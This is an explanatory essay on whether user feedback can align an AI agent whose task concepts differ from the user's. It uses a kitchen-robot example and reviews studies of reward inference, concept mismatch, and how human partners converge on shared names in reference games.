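# Can feedback align an agent whose task concepts differ from its user's?

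## Feedback, task concepts and the ways two sides can differ

People seldom write down in full what they want from an AI agent. Instead they give feedback, which is any signal about how a task should go, such as a demonstration, a correction while the agent works, a choice between two attempts, a score or a comment in plain words. From this feedback the agent has to infer a goal that also covers situations the person never mentioned. Researchers call this step reward inference, in which the agent looks for a function that scores behaviour as the person would. This is difficult because a person's feedback depends on how she divides up the task, and the agent may divide it up differently.

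A user wants a kitchen robot to carry fragile things slowly and everything else at normal speed, but the robot sorts objects only into glass and not glass. When it carries a wine glass slowly, she approves, and the two seem to agree. Then it carries a porcelain cup at full speed, and she stops it. The robot has no category that includes the cup and the wine glass but excludes the steel pans. It can slow down for everything that isn't glass, including the pans, or treat her correction as a mistake. Both responses are reasonable given the robot's categories, but they don't match what she meant.

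### How an agent learns from feedback

The most common kinds of feedback differ in what the user does. In a demonstration, the user takes the robot's arm and moves the wine glass to the table at the pace she likes. In a correction, she lets the robot start and pushes its arm when it goes wrong. In a comparison, she watches two attempts and picks the better one, and in a rating, she marks a single attempt as good or bad.

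Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one model can cover all of these. They treat each signal as a choice among options, whether or not anyone laid the options out. A comparison is a choice between two visible options, while a demonstration is a choice among all the movements the user could have shown. A correction is a choice among all the pushes she might have given, and the model translates each push into the path the robot would take if its movement bent smoothly to fit that push. People tend to judge a robot against what they expected of it, so Jeon and colleagues interpret a bad mark as a preference for the movement the user expected over the one she saw.

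People do not always pick the best option, and the model allows for that by making better options more likely without making them certain:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice)

The value is the score that the user's goal gives to the resulting behaviour, and beta (β) is how reliably she picks the better option. Dividing the expression by its sum over all the options turns it into a probability. Suppose carrying the porcelain cup slowly scores one point more than carrying it fast. With beta at 0, the user chooses at random and picks slow half the time. With beta at 1 she picks slow about 73% of the time, and with beta at 3 about 95%.

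The agent uses this model to infer the user's goal from their feedback. It starts with the set of goals it can consider, called its hypothesis space, and after each signal it shifts its belief towards the goals that make that signal likely. When the user prefers the slow attempt with the wine glass, the agent raises the probability of goals that favour slowness with glass and lowers the probability of the others.

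The formula does not specify how a goal should describe a situation, so the user and the robot may describe it differently. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) reviewed over a hundred robotics papers with this problem in mind. They point out that a person judges behaviour using her own representation of the task, while the robot interprets her input as if she were using the robot's. They call it unreasonable to assume that the two will match by themselves. The kitchen robot can consider only rules such as "glass slowly, the rest fast". Beta measures how well the user chooses by one of these rules, so no value of beta describes a user who chooses very well by a rule the robot cannot consider.

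### Five kinds of mismatch

A task concept is a way of grouping the situations in a task so that those in the same group are treated the same way. Because it groups situations and not just objects, a mug above an empty counter and the same mug above a sleeping cat may belong to different groups. A concept mismatch occurs when a person and an agent group the situations in the same task differently. A separating case is a situation that the two classify differently, such as the porcelain cup.

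*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) describes each side's understanding of a task as a frame made up of attributes, preferred values for those attributes, relations, constraints and priorities. It counts a difference in any of these as misalignment. For example, a designer asked to make a poster more appealing for a five-year-old may think of bright colours and cartoons when the client had less text and bolder shapes in mind. A grouping captures less than a frame, but it is easier to check, since one can give both sides the same situations and see where they sort them differently. It also keeps priorities separate from concepts. The paper's point that the match only has to be good enough for the task applies to groupings too, so the robot's crude division is sufficient in a kitchen that holds only wine glasses and steel pans.

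A designer also cannot choose one grouping that is right for everybody. Households already differ on where things belong, and *TidyBot* (2023), a project on robots that tidy homes, rejects a single generic plan for that reason.

The agent's grouping may be too coarse. Suppose the user wants crystal carried very slowly, everyday crockery slowly and pans at full speed, and the robot treats crystal and crockery as one group, "tableware". Each of the user's groups fits inside one of the robot's, but the robot has merged two that she keeps apart. Any single speed it chooses for tableware will be wrong for the crystal, the crockery or both.

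A grouping that is too fine does less damage. Suppose the robot keeps glass, porcelain and earthenware in separate groups, while the user wants all three carried slowly. The robot can express exactly what she wants, but it has no reason to apply what it learns about one group to another. She may approve of it carrying a wine glass slowly ten times and still see it carry a porcelain cup too fast. She has to give more feedback, and some cups may break in the meantime.

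With a cross-cutting grouping, neither side's groups fit inside the other's. The robot that knows only "glass" and "not glass" is an example. The user groups the porcelain cup with the wine glass, but the robot groups it with the steel pan. The opposite mismatch occurs with a thick glass chopping board, which the robot carries slowly because it is glass, although the board could survive a fall down the stairs. No pair of speeds for "glass" and "not glass" is right for all four objects.

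Sometimes the agent lacks a relevant feature, meaning a measurable aspect of a situation that it can use to evaluate behaviour. If the user cares about hairline cracks and the robot's camera cannot resolve them, a sound mug and a cracked mug look the same to it. The robot cannot separate the two until somebody adds a sensor or a new measurement, whereas a robot whose grouping is merely too coarse could split a group using information it already has. Bobu and colleagues think it unrealistic for designers to list in advance every feature that might matter to a person. They also warn against including features that have no bearing on the task. A robot that learned in a kitchen where all the fragile things stood on the top shelf may carry everything from that shelf slowly, which will look correct until someone rearranges the cupboard.

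In the remaining kind of mismatch, both sides use the same word, such as "fragile", but draw its boundary in different places. Suppose the robot applies it to whatever would shatter in a one-metre fall, and the user also applies it to things that chip. Her enamel bowl is then fragile to her but not to the robot. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe a 1973 experiment in which the linguist William Labov found that people put the border between cups and bowls at different heights and widths. A shared word can also hide any of the other mismatches because, as Subramonyam and colleagues note, a difference can stay latent while both sides keep using the same term.

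### Vocabulary, carelessness and values

Three other problems between the user and the robot are easy to mistake for a concept mismatch. The mildest is a difference in vocabulary. If the user says "delicate" and the robot's label for exactly the same things is "breakable", a one-line translation solves the problem. In *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, a study of how to gather knowledge from several experts, Shaw and Gaines distinguish four cases. Experts are in consensus when they use the same term for the same concept, in correspondence when they use different terms for the same concept, in conflict when they use the same term for different concepts, and in contrast when both term and concept differ. To tell these cases apart, Shaw and Gaines had one expert rate an agreed set of items on a scale that another expert had devised, without seeing the other's ratings. A user and a robot could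 do the same with twenty kitchen objects and the word "fragile".

Without such a check, words are poor evidence of whether the user's and agent's concepts match or differ. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, cite research on computer interfaces in which people's agreement on what to call a function ranged from only 0.07 to 0.18. An unfamiliar word from the user is therefore weak evidence that her concept is unfamiliar too.

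Careless feedback is harder to separate from a mismatch, because the two can look identical in the noisy-choice model. Suppose the user wants the porcelain cup carried slowly and the steel pan carried fast. The robot distinguishes only glass from not glass, so it receives two opposite answers about the same category. The best-fitting goal gives slow and fast the same value, which makes the probability of this pair of answers one quarter. A user who answered by tossing a coin would produce the same pair with the same probability. If she instead gives nine answers about cups and one about a pan, the best fit is a user who wants everything that is not glass carried slowly and answers accordingly 90% of the time. The robot then carries the pans slowly and treats her answer about the pan as a mistake. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) describes this confusion, and adds that a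 robot's representation may explain a person's input even when the input refers to something the representation leaves out.

Repeating a question helps distinguish carelessness from a difference in concepts, because careless answers tend to vary. Marti and colleagues asked 1,799 people to judge which of two animals or American politicians was more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every question came up twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two people picked at random agreed with each other only 50% of the time, so the disagreement was not mainly noise. Participants did not expect this disagreement. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them. Similarity judgements differ from instructions to a robot, and they do not reveal which differences would matter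 in a task. But the method still applies, since a user who gives the same answer about the pan on Monday and on Thursday is not being careless.

Two sides can group objects the same way and still differ in values. Two people in one household may agree on which objects are fragile but disagree about how much extra time to spend to avoid breaking a cup. To distinguish a difference in values from a mismatch in concepts, one can give the robot the user's own classification of the kitchen objects and let it try again. If it then behaves as she wants, the problem was its concept of fragility. If it now recognises the porcelain cup as fragile but still rushes, it has misjudged what she cares about.

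### The cracked mug

The tests are clear-cut when the objects are cups and pans, but less so with a user who calls a cracked mug "fragile" only when guests are present. She does this consistently, which rules out carelessness but leaves at least three possible interpretations.

Guests may make breakage matter more. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) study cases like this, such as a robot that may pass freely over a cold stove but must keep its distance from a hot one. They argue that the person's preference for safety over efficiency stays the same, and that heat only changes how much distance counts. They therefore ask people separately in which of two situations the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove, and which situation they prefer overall. With simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many preference queries as rival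 methods to reach the same accuracy, and twelve people taught a robot their own preferences in person. If the mug case works like the stove case, the robot should also slow down for wine glasses and undamaged cups when guests arrive.

Perhaps only the cracked mug changes category and the other objects stay as they were. Then the presence of guests is part of her concept, and a robot that cannot detect guests lacks a feature. Or she may not want the guests to see the crack, and is using "fragile" as a discreet way to say "not that one". In that case carrying the mug slowly does not help, and the robot should leave it in the cupboard.

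To distinguish between these, we need to look at the other objects as well as the mug. We have to see what she wants done with the wine glass when guests come, and whether handling the mug more slowly satisfies her.

If a task concept simply grouped the situations the user wants treated the same way, every change in the speed she wants would change the groups, and no difference would be left to count as a difference in values. Concepts and values are distinct only if the task concept is the grouping she uses to evaluate what the robot does, and that grouping stays fixed while her priorities change. For some people and some tasks, the two may not separate cleanly. The method of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues relies on a clean separation and on a robot that already registers the relevant facts. Their robot received data on stove heat and the fullness of the cup, but a robot's data might not include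 a crack or a guest.

### Must concepts come first?

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need matching concepts, or ways of grouping things, before anything else about them can be aligned. They observe that most discussion of AI alignment concerns value alignment, the effort to build systems that share human values. But people state and apply their values in terms of concepts, so two parties with different concepts may be unable even to identify what they disagree about. Humans can negotiate over values because they already conceive of the world in such similar ways, and nobody can assume that a machine does too.

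In one of their examples, an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist both use the word "motion", but the Aristotelian is explaining changes of quality and the Newtonian the paths of projectiles, so neither can assess the other's claims by his own standards. In another, a young child believes that a tall thin glass holds more juice than a short wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both, so child and adult may find it hard to agree on a fair division. This example is more relevant to feedback, because both may want equal shares and seem to disagree about fairness when the cause is that the child lacks the concept of volume. In a third, an image classifier had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. This is the closest to the kitchen robot and its top shelf, because the labels were right but the system formed the wrong group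 from them.

These cases show that a concept mismatch can wreck agreement about values, but they do not show that the concepts must be corrected first. Feedback might align concepts and values together. Children acquire the concept of volume partly through arguments about juice. Modern agents learn many of their features from data, so a robot that starts by sorting objects into glass and not glass might, after enough corrections about porcelain, revise both its groups and its goal. Rane and colleagues come close to granting this when they discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a system's outputs, a model learns to predict the rankings, and the system then trains against that model. They say that the method currently operates at the level of behaviour and that no one knows exactly how the resulting changes affect the system's concepts, which leaves open whether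 the method can align them. Several of the same researchers had already proposed, in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), that an agent should infer a person's concepts and rewards jointly.

Other findings also count against a strict order. Kabbach and Herbelot trained pairs of language models on different bodies of text, to represent speakers with different experience, and found that they could often align the two through dimensions that did not correlate with each other. They conclude that communication may need compatible concepts rather than shared ones. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, report that models whose internal representations were very close to or very far from those of humans learned new tasks from much less data than models in between. Both results weaken the idea that closer concepts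 are always better, but neither involves a person correcting an agent, so they don't show that feedback works when concepts differ. Feedback can also address the concept itself. *Rationalize* (2026) proposes that people should be able to tell a system "your concept of X is too broad" instead of just marking its answer wrong.

The porcelain cup illustrates a problem for the objection. When the user stops the robot, it could change its goal and carry all non-glass objects slowly, or it could change its concept and group the cup with the wine glass. Her correction fits both changes. Her impatience when the robot carries a steel pan slowly would show that the second change is right, provided that the robot can form the new group and someone happens to hand it a pan. The two positions disagree about whether ordinary feedback meets these conditions or whether the concepts need separate attention.

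## How human partners settle on a shared way of referring

Two people working on a task together may also divide it into different concepts, but they can talk as they work. Psychologists study this kind of talk with the reference game, in which one person, the director, describes items so that another, the matcher, can pick them out. The items are usually odd shapes without established names, so the pair has to agree on how to see each shape as well as what to call it. Most games repeat the same shapes over several rounds, so researchers can track how the wording changes.

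### One figure over six rounds

Robert Krauss and his colleagues devised the game in the 1960s, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) ran its best-known version in *Referring as a collaborative process*. The two students in each of eight pairs sat on opposite sides of a screen with identical sets of 12 cards. Each card showed a different tangram figure, a black silhouette made of seven simple shapes. One student, the director, described her cards one by one in a set order while the other, the matcher, tried to put his cards in the same order. Both could talk as much as they needed. Each pair played six rounds, and after each round the experimenters pointed out any misplaced cards and shuffled both sets.

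*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) quotes one of these pairs discussing a single figure. In the first round, the director said it looked like someone trying to climb stairs, with one foot way above the other. The matcher asked whether it had a diamond on the right side, on a slant. She said yes, he said he had found it, and she added that the diamond seemed to come off the back. This exchange took 54 words and six turns. In the third round, she called the figure "the person climbing the stairs" and he said "okay". By the sixth round, she said only "stair climber", and the exchange took four words.

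The other pairs did much the same. On average, directors used 41 words and 3.7 speaking turns per figure in the first round, and 8 words and about one turn in the last. Only 2% of the cards ended up in the wrong place.

Descriptions also got shorter within each round, since fewer cards remained to choose from. In the first round they shortened by 4.6 words with each successive card, but in the sixth by only 0.4. If the number of cards left were the only cause, the drop would be the same in every round. By the sixth round the pairs had a settled name for most figures, and they used it whether two or twelve cards were left.

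Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this as a process of proposal and acceptance. The director proposes a description, and the matcher accepts it by saying "okay" or letting her go on. If the description isn't good enough, either of them can expand it. One director described a figure as a guy holding his book to the left. The matcher asked "kind of standing up?" and the director agreed, so the description they accepted contained both parts. The matcher can also replace the description. When a director described a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat, her matcher asked whether she meant the guy pointing to the left. She did, and in the next round she used his description instead of her own. The share of placements that needed only a plain proposal and an immediate acceptance rose from 18% in the first round to 84% in the last.

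The general name for this work is grounding. Partners ground what they say by establishing that they have understood each other "well enough for current purposes" (Clark and Krych, 2004). Their common ground is what they then mutually believe they share. In an example from *Grounding in communication* (1991), Alan talks to Barbara about "my dogs" and means his feet. Even if Barbara knows the slang, the two of them must still reach the mutual belief that he is talking about his feet, so Alan needs some evidence from her.

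According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, partners try to minimize their combined effort, whereas older theories assumed that a speaker looks for the shortest phrase that identifies the object. A director may therefore give a description she knows is inadequate, because letting the matcher fix it takes less effort than planning a perfect one alone. She may be short of time, or she may not know which description the matcher would accept. In the second case, thinking harder would not help her, since only the matcher can tell her how he sees the figure.

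Partners sometimes still saw a figure differently. One director called a card "your monk and my machine-gun", which was enough to get it into place even though the pair had never agreed on what it looked like.

### When the matcher cannot respond

People might shorten their descriptions simply because they have practised them. Krauss and Weinheimer (1966) tested this in *Concurrent feedback, confirmation, and the encoding of referents in verbal communication* by controlling what the speaker heard back. Some speakers had a listener who could reply while they were talking, and others got no reply. The experimenters also rigged the reports on the listener's choices, so that some speakers heard that he was always right and others that he was wrong about half the time.

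Both manipulations changed the wording. Speakers shortened their descriptions most when the listener could reply and the reports were good. According to *Interaction in dialogue* (Catchpole, 2006), descriptions also got shorter without feedback, though less so, so practice had some effect too. The reports were rigged and carried no information about what the listener had understood, yet speakers adjusted to them. A user who watches the kitchen robot carry a wine glass slowly has a similar reason to explain less next time, whether or not the robot has understood what she means by "fragile".

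Real errors have a similar effect. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, had 83 pairs play the tangram game online by text chat. After every figure, the director saw which one the matcher had clicked, and the matcher saw the right answer. When a figure came round again, directors shortened its description more if the matcher had got it right the previous time than if the matcher had got it wrong. They were responding to trouble with that particular figure, since their description of the next figure, straight after a mistake, was no longer than usual. The rigged reports of 1966 remain stronger evidence of cause, because nobody assigned these errors at random and hard figures produce more of them.

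Matchers said less as the game went on. In the first round, 75% of them sent at least one message, but in the last only 4% did. Of these messages, 49% contained a question mark, so roughly half or more were questions.

The directors tended to drop whole phrases at once, such as "with arms out in front", and they kept nouns more often than other words. Hawkins and colleagues also found that directors were more likely to keep a word if they had used it for only one figure in the first round. Such words were still in use in the last round 24% to 31% of the time, compared with 2.5% to 6.6% for words picked at random from the first descriptions. The matcher can pick out the right card from "rabbit" but not from "leg", which could apply to half the cards.

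Hawkins and colleagues compared the meanings of descriptions as well as their words by turning each description into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for descriptions with similar meanings. From round to round, a pair's successive descriptions of a figure became more alike, while descriptions from different pairs became less alike. Many directors began with similar descriptions of one figure, such as a person raising their arms like a choir singer, but then settled on "choir singer", "ghost", "angel" or "flying". All of these names worked, so an outsider could not have predicted which one a given pair would settle on, and a designer could not have supplied it in advance.

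### Names that stick and names that shift

Partners tend to reuse the same words for the same thing, a tendency called lexical entrainment. Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation*, argued that this reuse reflects an agreement. When a director calls an object "the loafer", she proposes a way of seeing it. Once the matcher goes along with that proposal, the two have a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement on how to view and name the object.

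They supported this with three experiments on pictures of everyday things. In the first, pairs had to tell a loafer from other shoes, so they said "loafer" because "shoe" was too vague. When the other shoes disappeared, directors often went on saying "loafer", even though "shoe" would have been enough. In the second, directors kept the specific name more often if they had used it more often before. In the third, some directors changed partners, and they went back to the simpler name more readily than directors who stayed with the same matcher.

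Catchpole describes a rival explanation. In the model Pickering and Garrod proposed in 2004, people in conversation repeat each other's words largely through priming, a more or less automatic kind of imitation. If priming were the only cause, a director who had just said "stair climber" several times should say it to anybody.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark had already tested what happens when the listener changes. A director played six rounds with one matcher and then six more with another, using the same figures. The experiment varied where the second matcher spent the first six rounds.

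| Second matcher during the first six rounds | Words per figure, last round with first matcher | Words per figure, first round with second matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the director | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watched the figures and listened by video next door | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Did an unrelated task elsewhere | 8.2 | 30.4 |
| Heard everything but could not see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |

Directors opened with a settled name such as "the stair climber" for 86% of the figures when the matcher had sat beside them, but for only about 10% when the matcher had been elsewhere. With the newcomer, the directors' own practice helped a little in the first round, and after that their descriptions shortened at nearly the same pace as they had with the first matcher. Priming alone does not predict this difference between matchers, because the director's recent words were the same in every condition.

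Directors explained more to the matcher on video than to the matcher at their side, even though they knew both had the same information. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that people trust common ground more when the other person has taken part in the conversation, even silently. The two groups were not fully comparable, because the students in the video condition came from a different university, although they performed like the others in the first six rounds. The comparison also measures what directors believed their matchers knew, which may differ from what the matchers actually knew.

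Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tracked listeners' eye movements. After a speaker and a listener had settled on a name for an object, either that speaker or a newcomer called it something else. Listeners took longer to find the object when their original partner used the new name than when the newcomer did. They seem to have wondered why their partner would drop a name that worked. Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016), in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, point out that researchers still dispute how early and how strongly such knowledge of the partner affects comprehension.

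Ibarra and Tanenhaus found that partners can easily drop a name they have been using. Nine pairs built animal puzzles out of abstract pieces. At first they only picked the pieces out of a bin, without knowing what they would build, and one pair called a piece "the wrench". Then they received an unfinished animal, and that pair started calling the same piece "the leg" without discussing it. Pairs changed names more often in this building phase, and more of the changes came without any negotiation. On 16 occasions a piece didn't fit as the leg or other part it had been renamed after, and each time the pair went straight back to the old name.

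In their second experiment, 15 pairs slid picture tiles around a board. A pair might have been calling an abstract shape "the camel" when a hidden tile turned over and revealed a more realistic camel. People added a qualifying word or phrase to 19.6% of their references to the original picture before the second one appeared, and to 53.2% afterwards. How often they had used the plain name before made no difference, whereas in Brennan and Clark's second experiment people were less likely to give up a name they had used often.

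People seem to keep a name while it works and change it when the task demands something else, which would help reconcile the two sets of results. "Loafer" was more specific than necessary once the other shoes were gone, but it still identified the right picture. "The camel" no longer did so once there were two camels, and "the wrench" didn't indicate where the piece belonged on a lion. Brennan and Clark also saw people switch from "shoe" to "penny loafer" as soon as a second shoe appeared.

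Both partners in these experiments could see that the task had changed, which is probably why nobody needed to explain "the leg". A user who moves from tidying the kitchen to packing for a house move may start to use "fragile" differently and expect the robot to adopt the new meaning. If the robot can't tell that the purpose has changed, it will apply the old one. These games leave largely open the separate question of how far an agreed name carries over to objects the partners never discussed.

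### Hearing every word

Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers*, asked how much a third person could understand just by listening. Their overhearers heard everything a director and a matcher said and tried to arrange the same figures, but could not speak. The overhearers placed fewer figures correctly than the matchers did. Those who started listening in the third round did worse than those who listened from the beginning, but still far better than chance.

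The latecomers' trouble is no surprise, since they had missed the long descriptions behind the short names, but the other overhearers had heard every word that the matcher heard. Schober and Clark explain that the matcher could keep the conversation on a figure until he understood it, while the overhearer had to move on whenever the matcher was satisfied. If the overhearer saw a kneeling monk where the pair saw a man with a hook, nobody would offer him another description. This counts against what Schober and Clark called the autonomous view of conversation. *Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2000) describes that view as one in which the speaker delivers polished monologues to a passive listener.

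Overhearers still identify tangrams more accurately when they listen to a dialogue than when they listen to a monologue. Jean Fox Tree found this in 1999, and Catchpole replicated it. Fox Tree suggested two reasons. A dialogue may offer more than one way of seeing the figure, as when one partner calls it a chicken and the other an ice skater. It also contains more small words such as "oh" and "well", which can signal how the talk is going.

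An AI system that learns from recordings of people guiding somebody else is in much the same position as the overhearer. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on the limits of teaching grounding to models from recorded dialogue, draws on Herbert Clark's distinction between people who take part in a conversation and people who only hear it. The second group includes eavesdroppers who listen later, and a model trained on transcripts fits that description.

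The same thing can happen with corrections. Suppose the kitchen robot's successor learns from a log of the user's corrections. The old robot already carried glass slowly, so the log contains many corrections about porcelain cups and none about wine glasses. A new robot with different categories might conclude that she cares about porcelain but not glass. Her corrections responded to the old robot's mistakes, and the new robot makes different ones. Adding a record of everything the old robot did that she didn't correct would help, but it would not show how she would have responded to behaviour the old robot never tried.

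The analogy is weak in several places. Overhearers listened to one conversation in real time, while a model can go over thousands of conversations many times and compare how different pairs described the same thing. Overhearers also heard only the words, whereas a log of corrections can include the object, the movement and the outcome. These differences favour the model, but it may be worse off in another way, since the overhearers were people who saw shapes in broadly the same ways as the pair they listened to. Learning from stored feedback also differs from overhearing if the user was responding to this robot's own behaviour. In that case she addressed the feedback to the robot's mistakes, and it loses little by learning from them overnight.

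### What convergence depends on

Repetition lets a pair find out whether a description works, and they do not need much of it. The steepest drop in the tangram game came between the first and second rounds. But repetition helps only the people who take part in it. When the directors were given a new matcher, they had to build up their descriptions again.

A response has to arrive while it can still affect the exchange. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a study by Philip Cohen in which one person told another how to assemble a water pump, by telephone or keyboard. On the telephone, instructors more often asked the other person to identify a part before they went on. At the keyboard, people could not interrupt or time their replies as precisely, so they used coarser checks. The speed of speech isn't essential, though, since the pairs studied by Hawkins and colleagues converged by typing, but they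 did get a result after every figure. A single rating at the end of a day's housework gives the user and the robot much less information, because it does not show which of forty objects caused the trouble.

The evidence that partners need a shared stake in being understood is more indirect, and none of these experiments varied that stake. In the tangram game, both players wanted every card in the right place, so both had a reason to speak up. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think people set their standard of understanding by what they need. For example, people check each turning when they need directions to a house but let most details go when making conversation at a party. On this view, an agent that loses nothing by misunderstanding has little reason to ask for clarification unless its designers give it one.

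Partners also need the freedom to propose a different description. Matchers replaced the director's description outright for only 10% of figures in the first round, and hardly ever later, but a replacement could become the name both partners used from then on. A difference in rank can take this freedom away. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs mention a study of job interviews in which the interviewers often stopped to clear something up and the applicants never did. A robot that can only receive ratings is in the applicant's position, because it cannot ask whether the user means only glass or anything breakable.

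## Whether a shared name means a shared concept

When a director and a matcher both call a card "the stair climber", they may have agreed only on a label for that card and still see the other cards as before. Or they may have changed how they see the whole set, so that they now look for people doing things instead of triangles and squares. A user who has taught a robot to call the right ten objects "fragile" needs to know which has happened, because she wants it to handle the eleventh object properly too.

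On the label account, partners only attach a name to an item. On the concept account, settling on a name also changes how both partners group items. Their behavior with cards they have discussed fits either account, because a label and a concept both lead to the right card. The two accounts make different predictions about figures on new cards. If the label account is right, partners should describe these figures no more similarly than they would have before they met. If the concept account is right, they should describe and sort them more similarly than before, especially when the figures resemble ones they have discussed.

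### A maze and four ways to describe it

In the tangram game the same cards come back every round, so a pair needs only twelve tags. In *Saying what you mean in dialogue* (Garrod and Anderson, 1987), the things to describe kept changing. Two students in separate rooms saw the same maze of boxes joined by paths, and each had to move a marker to a goal. Gates blocked some of the paths, and neither student could see the other's marker. Each student's screen marked some boxes as switches, which the partner's screen did not show. When a student's partner moved onto one of her switches, her closed gates opened and her open ones closed, so she had to find out where he was and guide him there. Nearly all of the 1,396 descriptions of positions in the 56 games fit one of four schemes.

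| Scheme | How a player might describe one particular box | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Path | From the bottom right, go two along and two up | 36.8% |
| Coordinate | C4 | 23.4% |
| Line | Third column from the right, two from the bottom | 22.5% |
| Figural | The top left corner of the rectangle at the bottom right | 17.3% |

Garrod and Anderson found that partners came to use the same scheme. Among the 20 pairs whose two games they could compare, both partners mostly used the same scheme in 10 pairs in the first game and 19 in the second. About 29% of pairs would have matched by chance.

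A scheme is a task concept because it groups positions. A line scheme groups the boxes in a row, whether or not paths connect them, while a path scheme groups a box with those a player can reach from it. Partners' agreement on a scheme also covers boxes that neither has mentioned. After hearing "third row two along", a player would typically say something like "second row three along", using the same scheme for a different position.

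One pair's trouble describing a box counts against a possible defence of the label account, that the players were only copying a turn of phrase. These two players had been describing paths, such as one along and one up from a corner. Then one of them landed on a box two above the bottom left corner that could be reached from the corner only by a long detour. "Two up" would have been the simplest description, and both players had the words for it, but the speaker instead explained that there was a box, then a gap, then a box and another box. In a path scheme "two up" means two steps along the paths, so it did not fit that box.

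In another pair, one player used "row" for a horizontal line of boxes. His partner then used it for a vertical line, and the first player adopted that meaning. Before he did, a count of shared words would have shown agreement on "row" even though the two meant different things by it.

Players openly discussed their schemes in only 15 of the games, and the schemes they negotiated there fitted just 59% of their later descriptions. Mostly, players used whatever scheme had made sense of their partner's last description. As long as a player could interpret her partner's words by her own scheme, she assumed that he had the same one, and she could be wrong. In a five-by-five grid, the middle box is C3 whichever corner the players count from, so two players can agree on its name while using different schemes. They could discover the difference from a box that is B2 for someone counting from the top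 left but D4 for someone counting from the bottom right.

Garrod and Anderson found strong evidence that partners agreed on more than names for single boxes in the maze, but they inferred the players' concepts of the maze entirely from what the players said about it.

### How misunderstanding changes a scheme

Players also changed schemes as they gained experience. In the first game, nine players relied mainly on figures and four on coordinates, but in the second, two relied mainly on figures and 11 on coordinates. Rows and coordinates carry over to a new maze more easily than figures and paths, which depend on the layout of a particular maze.

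Priming can explain why partners keep using the same scheme but not why they move to a new one together. Mills and Healey (2006), in *Clarifying spatial descriptions*, point out that if priming determined the choice, players would settle on the scheme they had used most often. They add that an abstract description isn't a shortened version of a concrete one. "Stair climber" is a shortened description of the same figure, but players who say "C4" have divided the maze up differently from players who say "two along and two up".

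Mills and Healey then tested whether misunderstanding affects these changes. Pairs played twelve mazes while typing to each other. In 21 pairs, the software occasionally inserted a fake query that seemed to come from the partner. Some repeated a word from the description and others just asked "what?" or something similar. None of these players reported noticing that the queries were fake. Another 12 pairs played without fake queries and converged on coordinates. The 21 pairs also moved towards abstract schemes, but more slowly, and had not converged on coordinates by the last maze.

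Queries had little immediate effect. Players kept the same scheme in 71% of the replies that described a position. Of the 41 replies that changed scheme, 27 went back to a path or a figure. Mills and Healey suggest that the queries made players less confident in the conversation as a whole, and therefore more conservative in their descriptions.

*Running Repairs* (Healey, Mills and colleagues, 2018) reports what looks like the opposite result. This time the software altered queries that players had really sent. When one player asked a specific question such as "on the left?", the other saw a vague one such as "huh?". These pairs moved quickly to abstract schemes. Replacing "okay" with a hesitant "umm" had no significant effect.

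The two experiments may have produced different results because only the later one exaggerated confusion that players really had. In 2006 the software queried descriptions that the partner may often have understood already. In 2018 a player had a question, and making it vaguer may have led the other player to rethink the whole description instead of making a small repair. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly. If it is right, an agent could hold its user back by asking for clarification at random, but could help the two of them find a better scheme by asking when it is confused.

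### Building and learning together

Markman and Makin (1998), in *Referential Communication and Category Acquisition*, ran two studies of how communication affects people's categories as well as their words. They found that communication synchronized different people's categories. It also drew people's attention to what the objects had in common and to differences connected with those common features, which people also attend to in categories they already have.

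*Lexical entrainment without conceptual pacts?* (Bangerter, Mayor and Knutsen, 2020) studied partners who had to talk about Lego pieces as they built model cars together. It reports that pairs who went on to build a similar car extended their existing names to pieces they had not used before. This is hard to fit with a strict label account, in which a name is only a tag for one piece, because such a tag does not determine which other pieces the name applies to.

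Talking can also help people learn categories that an experimenter has fixed in advance. Voiklis (2008), in *A Thing Is What We Say It Is*, had people work alone or in pairs to discover the functions of unfamiliar objects, and the pairs also had to invent names for them. A later paper by Voiklis and Corter reported that agreeing on names broadened people's attention to the features that mattered for an object's function and improved their learning.

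When a task has a right answer, partners may become more alike simply because both are getting closer to it. There is no right answer to what a particular user means by "fragile", or to whether a tangram looks more like an angel or a ghost. So if two people describe tangrams more alike after a conversation, it can't be because both got closer to the right answer.

### Figures the partners never discussed

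Eliav, Ji and colleagues (2023) studied how names agreed for one figure extend to entirely different figures, in two studies with 240 people (*Semantic uncertainty guides the extension of conventions to new referents*). Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 151 pairs in *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects*.

The study used ten sets of three tangrams from a large collection. The figures within a set resembled each other to varying degrees, and in one set all three were identical. Partners played a reference game with one figure from each set. They described the other 20 before and after the game but did not discuss them during it.

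The two people first worked alone, each typing one description of each of the 20 figures. They then played 30 rounds with the other ten figures, taking turns as director and matcher. Five of these figures came up five times each, and the other five once. The partners could chat freely and learned after each choice whether it was right. Finally, they took turns describing the original 20 figures to each other, but the director could send only one message, the matcher could not reply, and neither learned whether the choice was right.

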